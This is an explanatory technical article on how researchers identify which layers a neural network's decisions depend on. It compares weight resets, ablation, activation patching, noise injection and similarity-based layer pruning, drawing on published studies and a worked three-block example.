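# Identifying the layers a neural network's decision depends on: interventions, their validation, and comparison with probing and attribution

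## What it means for a decision to depend on a layer

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and Kimi K3, a much larger model from July 2026, has 93, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often want to know which layers a given decision depends on. They usually find out by changing one layer, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Doing this for every layer gives a ranking. There are several reasonable ways to change a layer, and they can produce quite different rankings.

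People want such rankings for different reasons. A ranking narrows the search for anyone trying to explain why a model gave some answer. It also helps engineers who want a model that is smaller and cheaper to run find layers they can delete. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, name explanation and this kind of compression as the two main uses. Someone fine-tuning a model (training it further on a new task) may want to update only some of its layers. People who monitor models for unsafe behaviour have to choose a layer to watch and, if they want to correct the behaviour, where to intervene. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one measurement to choose a single layer for detection and another to choose five consecutive layers for correction.

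### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A layer is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular input are its activations, and they differ from input to input. An experimenter can change either the weights or the activations.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Each layer, which many papers call a block, has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

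vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running vector the residual stream, which is now the usual name. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the vector for the input tokens plus everything the layers so far have contributed. A contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. This makes it harder to rank layers, because the stream after layer 20 contains the contributions of layers 1 to 20, and finding something there is little evidence about layer 20 in particular.

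Some recent models don't use just a single stream. *GHC* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams, typically no more than four, and mix them from layer to layer. Several recent language models use a simplified version. In Kimi K3, layers can also draw on earlier layers' streams through an attention score. You can still remove a layer from such a model, but its contribution is no longer added to one plain sum, so tracing where it goes takes more care.

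### Scoring a decision

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. In a language model, every token in the vocabulary gets a logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

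Measuring how far a decision moved requires a decision metric, a number that scores the decision. One option is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network's top answer is right. Another is loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. Other options are that probability itself and the logit difference (the margin), which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. After "The Colosseum is in", for example, the logit difference could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

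The size of a layer's effect can depend heavily on the metric. Suppose only two answers are possible, so that a margin of D gives the favoured answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−D)). A layer that raises the margin by 2, from −1 to 1, raises the probability from 27% to 73% and flips the decision. If the margin is already 4, the same increase raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8% and leaves accuracy unchanged.

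Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when metrics conflict, roughly because layers add to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. A given contribution therefore changes the difference by about the same amount whatever the other layers have contributed. But the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that damages the network can look helpful if it lowers the logit of a wrong answer that was ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits too, and computing several metrics, since this takes almost no time compared with running the network.

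### Watching and intervening

Suppose someone records the activations of layer 20 while a chatbot handles a few thousand requests, and finds that they predict very well whether it will refuse. This doesn't establish that the refusal depends on layer 20, because an earlier layer may have produced both the pattern at layer 20 and, by a route that bypasses layer 20, the refusal. Similarly, a barometer's reading predicts rain, but changing the reading would not change the weather.

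Intervening on a system is the right kind of experiment for testing what depends on what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), which means cutting X off from whatever normally determines it, fixing it at x, and letting the rest of the system run by its usual rules. In a neural network, this means setting some part to a chosen value and letting everything after it compute as usual.

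Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, applied the do-operation to whole layers of very small classifiers. They set every unit in a layer to random values and measured the mutual information between those values and the next layer's. Mutual information measures only correlation when a layer's values come from data, but because the experimenters set the values at random, any information the next layer shared with them must have come from the layer's effect on it.

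Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. Recordings that predict refusal support only the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. An intervention that changes the refusal rate supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the refusal). A third kind of claim, which the paper ranks above both, is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt with which it had wrongly complied. Even when true, such a claim does not establish what the change would do on other prompts.

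Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because the same network can process the same prompt twice, once with the network unaltered and once with it altered, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) add in *The Hydra Effect* that the experimenter knows every weight and can read every activation. However, nobody knows which parts of the network are meaningful to vary. They vary whole layers, which they concede is probably too coarse.

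### Direct and total effects

A change to one layer's output affects the logits directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by altering what later layers compute. The total effect includes both, while the direct effect is the change in the logits when the later layers' outputs are held fixed.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a birth-control pill. The pill may directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers that risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis themselves. The total effect combines both routes, so unlike the direct effect, it varies with how likely the women were to become pregnant without the pill.

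For a layer and a single input, the definitions McGrath and colleagues use come to this:

- Total effect: set the layer's output to a new value, let all later layers recompute, and subtract the ordinary metric from the new one.
- Direct effect: set the layer's output to the new value, hold every other layer's output at what it was in the ordinary run, and subtract in the same way.

A layer's direct effect on the decision depends on the values at which one holds the other layers. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if aspirin is held at one tablet, but none if it is held at zero, the untreated level. McGrath and colleagues hold the other layers at their values from an ordinary run, which gives what Pearl calls the natural direct effect. The indirect effect is the part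 that passes through the intermediate steps. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in a neural network, which is nonlinear.

The gap between the two measures is large in practice. McGrath and colleagues applied both to the attention and MLP parts of a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. Changes to early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Changes to the last layers had almost entirely direct effects, because few layers follow them. For the layers in between, the two measures agreed much less than the researchers expected, partly because later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier one.

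An intervention can also remove only part of a layer's influence. Besides removing a layer entirely, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, which measures how much that later layer depends on it. Another variant removes the layer only while the model processes the prompt, to test whether the layer's contribution at that stage influences the tokens generated afterwards.

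### Four meanings of "important layer"

An intervention needs a target and a replacement value, and different choices answer different questions. Claims that a layer is important usually rest on one of these four:

- Does the decision need the layer's learned weights?
- Does it need the layer's computation?
- Does the layer carry what distinguishes this input from another?
- Can the decision be changed there?

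To test whether a decision depends on a layer's learned weights, an experimenter resets them to their values before training, or to fresh random values, and leaves the layer running. The resulting change in the decision metric is the layer's reset criticality. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method on a 30-layer model, replacing each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. This tests something slightly different, whether the layer needs weights of its own. The scores come from ten English sentences, which is very little data for ranking thirty layers.

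Ablation tests whether a decision needs a layer's computation by removing the layer's contribution, either by skipping the layer or by substituting zero, an average or another input's value. A trained layer's necessity is the rise in loss or fall in margin when it is skipped. Resetting a layer can give a different result from skipping it, because a layer with random weights still adds something to the residual stream, and a random addition can do more harm than adding nothing.

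Finding out how the information a layer carries differs between two inputs requires a run on each. In activation patching, the experimenter copies a layer's activation from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them identifies the parts of the network that process who the person is. Another part might establish that the answer should be a country. Because it does this for both prompts, swapping its activation changes nothing, even if removing it would ruin both answers.

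The other three answers don't settle the practical question of whether one can change the decision at a layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that finding a mechanism and verifying it causally does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. Being able to read a property from a layer guarantees even less. Steering means adding a vector to a layer's activations to change what the model does. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares the layer where steering works best with the layer where a probe (a separately trained classifier) reads a property best, in three models that handle several kinds of media. The best steering layer lay between 48% and 74% of the way through all three networks, while the best layers for reading lay at 29%, 81% and 100%. Although the comparison covers only three models, the mismatch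 is wide enough that the most readable layer looks like a poor guide to where to steer.

### One decision or an average over many

Each of these questions can be asked about a single prediction or about a dataset, and a ranking for one can be useless for the other. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed block 14 from the language model OLMo, accuracy fell by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions. Removing block 23 from another model, Mistral, raised accuracy on the maths set by about 25% and lowered it on the coding set by about 6%. If the results were averaged over both datasets, each block's score would not describe its effect on either one.

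Whether a layer is dispensable can vary even between individual inputs. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, used a search procedure to skip or repeat layers in four language models, separately for each maths problem. For 71.9% of the problems a model already solved with its normal pass, the search also found a correct solution that ran fewer layers. Some of these solutions may have been right by chance, since the search could try many layer sequences and accepted any that gave the right answer. For most of the models, harder problems relied more on skipping and repeating layers.

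Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If removing a layer raises the margin by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, its average effect is zero and it falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though it affects every decision. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would rank it much higher.

### The three-block example

A network with three blocks is small enough to score by hand with every method. Its residual stream holds just three numbers. The number x equals the input s, which is either +1 or −1, while u and d both start at 0. Then:

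- Block 1 adds x to u.
- Block 2 adds 2u to d.
- Block 3 adds 1.5(u − d/2) to d.

The margin D is the final value of d. The network picks answer A if D is positive and answer B if D is negative. A is correct when s = +1, and B is correct when s = −1. The fixed coefficients stand in for learned weights, and x, u and d are the activations. The network has no tokens or attention.

| | x, u, d when s = +1 | x, u, d when s = −1 |
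|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| After block 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| After block 2 | 1, 1, 2 | −1, −1, −2 |
| After block 3 | 1, 1, 2 | −1, −1, −2 |

With s = +1, block 3 adds 1.5(1 − 2/2) = 0, so D = 2. With s = −1, it adds 1.5(−1 + 2/2) = 0, so D = −2. In a two-way choice, the correct answer then has a probability of 88% in each run. The plain average of D over the two runs is 0, the same as for a network that favours neither answer, so any average must use the margin towards the correct answer, which is D when s = +1 and −D when s = −1.

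Block 3 compares u with half of d. It adds nothing in either run because blocks 1 and 2 leave those two quantities equal, so someone who only watched the network would see no reason to keep it. An intervention on an earlier block can make the two quantities unequal, and block 3's output is then nonzero.

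## Resetting a layer's trained weights

Training starts from random weights, drawn from a chosen distribution, and adjusts them step by step. An experimenter can therefore undo a layer's training in two ways:

- Re-initialisation puts back the weights the layer had before training.
- Re-randomisation draws fresh weights for the layer from the same distribution.

Either way, the experimenter keeps the other layers' trained weights and doesn't retrain the network. A layer's reset criticality can depend heavily on which of the two methods the experimenter uses.

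In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced both tests. They called a layer critical if resetting it severely reduced the network's performance, and ambient if the reduction was negligible. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast in their networks was sharp enough not to need one. In the 2022 journal version, they replaced "ambient" with "robust".

### Critical and ambient layers

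The simplest network Zhang and colleagues tested classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. It has three layers of 256 units each, followed by an output layer with a score for each of the ten digits. Re-randomising any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initialising a layer, which restores the weights it had before training, seriously reduced accuracy only when applied to the first layer.

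Both resets leave the layer with random weights, but their effects likely differ so much because the other layers were trained alongside its initial random weights and remain compatible with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a wide network, learning in the first layer is enough, while the later layers act as random projections, which mix its outputs in fixed, random proportions. A fresh draw changes the proportions that the rest of the network was trained with.

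In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) ran the same tests on 100 networks trained on MNIST. Each network had five layers of 512 units and an output layer, and their average accuracy was 96.8%. The table gives the average changes, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer reset | Accuracy, re-initialised | Loss, re-initialised | Accuracy, re-randomised |
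|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | +1.23 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | +0.29 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | +0.30 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | +0.32 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | +0.36 | −87.0 |
| Output | −7.0 | +0.52 | −86.8 |

Re-randomising any layer reduces accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits. Re-initialising layer 2 lowers accuracy more than three times as much as re-initialising layer 5, but re-initialising layer 5 raises the loss more, so the ranking of layers depends on the metric. With layer 5 re-initialised, the networks still gave their original answer on 96% of the images, so most of the extra loss must come from lower confidence in answers that didn't change.

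Whether a layer is critical depends on more than its position. When Zhang and colleagues made their MNIST networks wider, the later layers became less sensitive to re-initialisation. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs. When a network has more capacity than its task requires, much of the learning seems to happen in a few layers.

### Convolutional and residual networks

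Zhang and colleagues also tested two families of larger image classifiers. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image. They had more critical layers than the digit network, but these were still concentrated near the input. In ResNets, or residual networks, each block adds its output to a running stream, as a transformer layer does. Their critical blocks were spread through the network. A ResNet has several stages, and the first block of each changes the size of the representation, so the stream cannot pass around that block unaltered. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network with the sensitive layers near its start.

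Residual blocks that withstood re-initialisation also withstood re-randomisation, unlike the later layers of the digit network. Zhang and colleagues think the signal that bypasses such a block may dominate what the block adds, so a random addition does little harm.

They measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives test error rates in per cent. The single-reset column averages over all residual blocks except the first in each stage, and the last two columns also concern those blocks.

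| Network | Trained normally | One block re-initialised | Trained with the blocks frozen | Trained without the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

In the deepest network, undoing all of a block's training added less than one percentage point of error on average. In ResNet-50, the added error varied widely between blocks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

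Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without batch normalisation (rescaling activations during training) or weight decay (pulling weights towards zero), because both techniques themselves change the weights or activations. Leaving them out made the networks weaker than they could have been. With both techniques, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet was 25.0%, and the division into critical and ambient layers remained pronounced, so the division doesn't seem to be limited to poorly trained networks.

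### Resetting several layers at once

Resetting several layers together generally does harm even when resetting each one alone does not. In an MNIST network with five layers of 256 units, re-initialising every layer after the first did clear damage, although each could be reset alone. Resetting every other layer did much less damage, so about half the layers could be reset together. Zhang and colleagues found the same in ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, where resetting all the ambient blocks gave poor results, but a different grouping let them reset about half the layers with much less damage.

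They also trained ResNets with the blocks frozen at their random starting weights. ResNet-101 reached an error of 36.0% on ImageNet, about three percentage points worse than with normal training. Resetting a whole group of blocks after normal training raised the error far more. So the trained blocks matter collectively, but when they are frozen from the start, the other layers can adapt and learn much of what the blocks would have learned.

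### Module criticality

A layer can also be reset partially. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) examined how far a layer's weights can be moved back towards their starting values before performance suffers. They worked with modules, each a single linear transformation such as one convolution, so a residual block contains several.

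Write θ⁰ for a module's starting weights and θᶠ for its final ones. The weights part of the way between them are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

At α = 1 the module is fully trained, and at α = 0 it is fully re-initialised. Chatterji and colleagues also add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and compute the average error on the training set. The module criticality is

μ = the smallest value of α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ² for which the average training error is at most ε

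Here α and σ each range from 0 to 1, the other modules keep their trained weights, and ε is an error rate chosen in advance (0.1 in the main experiments). The term ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖ is the distance the weights moved in training (the square root of the sum of their squared changes). The numerator is therefore the squared distance still left between the module and its starting point.

Suppose training moved two modules' weights a distance of 10 each. If the best setting for one is α = 0.2 with noise of 0.5, its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.25 = 16. If the other needs α = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only 0.1, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.01 = 8,100. A module that can return fully to its starting weights has a criticality of zero. Chatterji and colleagues picture a valley of low loss running from the trained weights to the starting ones. The valley stays wide all the way for an uncritical module,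 but for a critical one it narrows or its floor rises near the starting weights.

Chatterji and colleagues studied generalisation, meaning how well a network does on new data compared with its training data. Weights that can return to their starting values contain nothing the network needs from the training data, so the network is in effect simpler than its size suggests. They added up the criticality of all the modules and derived an upper limit on test error that grows with a version of this sum. Across nine architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the ranking by total criticality agreed with the ranking by generalisation on 28 of the 36 pairs. This gives a Kendall's tau (agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs) of 0.55, against 0.42 for the best alternative measure. Tau was also 0.55 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but VGG11 had the third-worst generalisation of the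 nine there, even though its criticality was the lowest and so predicted the best.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) applied an extended version of the measure to fine-tuned networks and found that modules closer to the output were more critical.

Measuring criticality by resetting weights takes many runs of the network, but nobody has found a reliable way to infer it from the weights alone. In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious relation between how far training had moved a layer's weights and how critical the layer was. Chatterji and colleagues found that critical and uncritical modules had similar spectra, which summarise how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested an exponent fitted to the spectrum, which some researchers use to judge how well a layer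 has been trained. After re-randomisation, the exponent's average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.006 in a ResNet-34 and −0.036 in a vision transformer.

### The effect of the training method

Zhang and colleagues thought ambient layers followed a regular enough pattern that one could usually identify them from the architecture alone. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested this on fifty models that shared an architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) but were trained with different methods.

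They re-randomised one layer at a time and compared the network's output probabilities before and after. Their criticality score is the average, over 10,000 images, of the cosine distance between the two lists of probabilities (one minus the cosine of the angle between them). It is 0% if the probabilities don't change and approaches 100% if they move to entirely different classes. Unlike accuracy, this score also changes when the network swaps one wrong answer for another.

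One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36% across the fifty models, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which mixes photographs with abstract pictures such as fractals. No layer was ambient in every model, but a few were critical in all of them, including the first convolution and the output layer. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, made layers more critical on average, and stronger alterations increased this effect. Modern training recipes tended to make early layers more critical and later ones less so.

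So the architecture alone does not determine which layers are ambient. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is inexact because they reset whole residual blocks, while Gavrikov and colleagues reset single layers within them. But the fifty models differ only in their training, and that difference made a mostly dispensable layer critical.

Gavrikov and colleagues also found only weak support for a link between criticality and performance. Across all fifty models, those with higher average criticality tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.46). Without the adversarially trained models, which tend to be less accurate and more critical, the correlation weakened to −0.17. They considered a causal connection unlikely.

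More recently, Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised the layers of the transformers GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large one at a time, with ten random draws for each layer, and found that this often had a negligible effect on performance. Developers rarely publish a model's starting weights, so re-randomisation is the only reset available for most released models. The exception in their study was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They ran both resets on it, and the results were in line with those from the small networks.

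### Resetting the three-block example

Suppose that every coefficient in the three-block example started training at 0.1 and ended at 1 in block 1, 2 in block 2 and 1.5 in block 3. Re-initialising a block sets its coefficient back to 0.1. With s = +1, resetting block 1 reduces u to 0.1, so block 2 adds 0.2 to d, block 3 adds 1.5(0.1 − 0.1) = 0, and D = 0.2. Resetting block 2 instead makes d 0.1 when it reaches block 3, which adds 1.5(1 − 0.05) = 1.425, so D = 1.525. Resetting block 3 leaves D at 2, because its coefficient multiplies u − d/2, which is zero.

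| Block reset | D when s = +1 | Fall in margin | Probability of correct answer | Accuracy | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 55% | 100% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.525 | 0.475 | 82% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.195 | 1.805 | 55% | 100% | 15% |

When s = −1, D has the opposite sign and everything else in the table is the same. No reset changes the sign of D, so no block is critical when measured by accuracy. When measured by the margin, block 1 stands out. The last row reproduces the problem with joint resets. Resetting block 2 alone lowers the margin by 0.475 and resetting block 3 alone doesn't lower it, but resetting both lowers it by 1.805, slightly more than resetting block 1 does.

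Re-randomisation can produce a different result with almost the same numbers. If the fresh draw for block 1 is −0.1, then D is −0.2 when s = +1 and 0.2 when s = −1. Both decisions flip, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero. One random draw is therefore not enough. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over three draws, and the standard error was still as high as 45% for a few layers in some models.

### What a reset measures

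Reset criticality measures how much a decision depends on the changes training made to a layer's weights. The network may still need an ambient layer. Resetting the later layers of the MNIST networks to their initial weights does little harm, but replacing those weights with different random ones makes the network fail. Similarly, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 did better on ImageNet with frozen random blocks than without those blocks.

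Finding that a layer is critical also does not establish that the network stores what it has learned there. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this for memorised examples. They randomly mislabelled 10% of the training images, so that a network could reproduce those labels only by memorising them. They then reset individual layers to their weights from earlier in training and scored the network separately on the mislabelled and correctly labelled images. Much the same layers were critical for both. These layers differed between architectures, and the final layers, where earlier work had located memorisation, mattered little.

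In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues re-initialised one layer of a small ResNet at a time, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images. The other layers must therefore have held the information needed to recover those labels. If the network doesn't recover them, this doesn't show that the retrained layer had held that information, because retraining may settle on different weights that don't recover the labels. With one layer of an MNIST network, the share of mislabelled images given their wrong labels passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

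The main weakness of resets is that random weights add noise, which can itself do damage. ResNet-50 had a higher error on ImageNet with frozen random blocks (44.4%) than without those blocks (41.5%). The damage can also depend on the random values chosen. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that grouped the weights of a single matrix into clusters, each with one shared value, and then randomised those values. In every layer and model tested, random values did less harm when they preserved the order of the clusters' values from smallest to largest than when they scrambled it. In layer 1 of a Llama model, random replacement values raised the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) to 2,260.

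The three-block example can isolate the noise from re-randomisation. Block 3 adds 1.5u − 0.75d, so suppose it has two separate weights, 1.5 for u and −0.75 for d, and re-randomisation replaces them with −0.8 and −0.4. With s = +1, the block then adds −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 and D falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes block 3 look nearly as critical as block 1. But the trained block was adding nothing in this run, so the whole fall comes from the random weights.

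## Removing a layer's computation

Ablation avoids the noise that resets add, because it removes the layer's contribution while the rest of the trained network runs as usual. A layer's necessity is

N = loss with the layer skipped − loss of the full network

For a single token, N is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct token's probability falls. If skipping a layer halves the probability, N = ln 2, or about 0.69. When N is averaged over a text, skipping the layer multiplies perplexity by e^N. A negative N means the network predicts better without the layer.

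In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) computed N for every layer of three Qwen3 models and of Llama 3 8B, using general-knowledge texts and instructions in English and Chinese. In the Qwen3 models, the early layers scored highest and N gradually declined towards the output. The researchers used the scores to choose which layers to copy and train on a new subject, although a layer with low necessity may not be a good one to train.

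### What takes the layer's place

Skipping is the simplest ablation, but an experimenter can also put something in place of the layer's contribution, or disturb it.

| Intervention | What the stream receives from the layer |
|---|---|
| Skip, or replace with zero | Nothing |
| Replace with the mean | The layer's average contribution over many inputs |
| Resample | The layer's contribution on another input, chosen at random |
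| Add noise | The layer's own contribution plus random numbers |

In a residual network, replacing a layer's contribution with zero is the same as skipping the layer, because the residual stream passes through unchanged. Setting the stream itself to zero after the layer also erases what every earlier layer added.

Skipping a layer can exaggerate its importance if the layer adds the same thing on every input and the rest of the network relies on it. Suppose block 3 of the three-block example also added 3 to d on every input, and the network subtracted 3 at the end. The network's decisions would stay the same. But if someone skipped block 3, D would be −1 when s = +1 and −5 when s = −1. The network would answer B every time and accuracy would fall to 50%, even though block 3's contribution doesn't depend on the input. Replacing that contribution with its average, 3, would leave both decisions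 unchanged.

The mean may be a value that the layer never produces. For example, if a layer adds +1 and −1 equally often, its average contribution is 0. Resampling always uses a value that the layer does produce, but that value carries information about the input it came from. Resampling can therefore push the network towards a wrong answer, whereas the mean only removes support for the right one.

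Adding noise to a layer blurs its contribution without removing it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Shallow Wins* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics, using 50 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They added noise to one layer at a time, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the layer's activations. They scored each layer by dividing the fall in accuracy by the usual accuracy. Layer 6 scored 0.34, so the model solved about ten fewer problems if its usual accuracy on these 50 was close to the 61% it achieved on a larger set.

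Sahoo and colleagues added the noise to the stream after each layer, so it also corrupted what the earlier layers had contributed. The score therefore measures how sensitive the rest of the network is to a disturbance at that depth, and layer 6's score may have little to do with that layer's own contribution. Layers 0, 18, 21 and 27 had negative scores, although the printed formula doesn't allow scores below zero. The researchers suggest that noise may sometimes suppress unhelpful processing, but with only 50 problems, chance seems a more likely explanation. They call the signals coarse and recommend finer techniques such as activation patching.

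### Why residual networks survive skipping

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a 15-layer VGG network fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. Deleting a single block from a 54-block residual network usually caused no noticeable change, which was surprising at the time. Deleting a block that reduces the resolution of the representation had a modest effect.

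Their explanation starts by writing out what a residual network computes. If y₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

At each block, the signal can go through the block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Skipping one block removes half of them. A VGG network has only one route, which passes through every layer.

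Losing half the routes does little harm because most of the lost routes are long ones. Removing one of n blocks leaves (n − x)/n of the routes that pass through x blocks. In the 54-block network, this leaves 81% of the routes through 10 blocks but 26% of those through 40. Veit and colleagues also found that almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes. To favour these short routes, they trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network.

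The routes are not really separate, though. Block 2 receives y₀ + f₁(y₀) as a single vector, and because it is nonlinear, its output is not the sum of what it would do with each part. The three-block example is linear, so there the routes do add up exactly. With s = +1, the input reaches D in three ways:

- through blocks 1 and 2, contributing 2
- through blocks 1 and 3, contributing 1.5
- through all three blocks, contributing −1.5

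The total is 2. Skipping block 2 leaves only the second route, so D = 1.5. Skipping block 3 leaves only the first route, so D stays at 2. Every route passes through block 1, so skipping it makes D zero.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, give a complementary explanation for language models. When a layer is removed, the next one receives the removed layer's input instead of its output. This mismatch should generally be very damaging, because the next layer was trained on that output. But if the removed layer changed the stream only slightly, the next layer's input is almost the same as before. An early mismatch also passes through more layers than a late one, so Gromov and colleagues expected early layers to be harder to remove.

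Transformers turned out to be about as robust as residual image classifiers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight language models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

### Pruning the deeper layers

If a model can lose a layer without much harm, engineers can make it cheaper to run by deleting the layers it needs least. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, chose these layers with a score called Block Influence:

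Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the stream before the layer and the stream after it

A layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero. This score comes from running the network without any intervention. Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring layers, about 27% of the total, from Llama-2-7B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67.

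The gap between metrics was even wider in a quantised copy of the model, which stores its weights at lower precision. Deleting nine of its 32 layers left the MMLU score almost unchanged (43.2 before and 43.4 after) but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, an increase in loss of about 1.6 per token. Whether the nine layers seem necessary therefore depends on the metric.

To find the run of consecutive layers whose removal should matter least, Gromov and colleagues compared the stream's direction before and after each run. They then "healed" the pruned model with a small amount of fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its MMLU accuracy collapsed to chance, Mistral 7B about 35%, and Qwen models about 20%. The removable layers were mostly deep, but usually didn't include the last layer.

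Healing makes it hard to tell from these results whether the original model needed the missing layers, because a healed model's score shows whether the remaining layers can learn to compensate for them. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, deleting the deepest layers apart from the last. Accuracy on question-answering tests quickly fell to near chance without healing, but after healing this method did about as well as the more careful one. So the original model needed many of those deep layers, even though a slightly retrained one could do without them.

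Similarity scores don't measure necessity either. Men and colleagues found that Block Influence tended to be higher for layers whose removal raised perplexity more. But the stream tends to grow longer with depth while each layer's contribution stays about the same size, so later layers tend to change the stream's direction less. Men and colleagues derive this for transformers with random starting weights, and deep layers in trained models also produce outputs similar to their inputs. A small change can still matter if it is in a direction that separates two answers.

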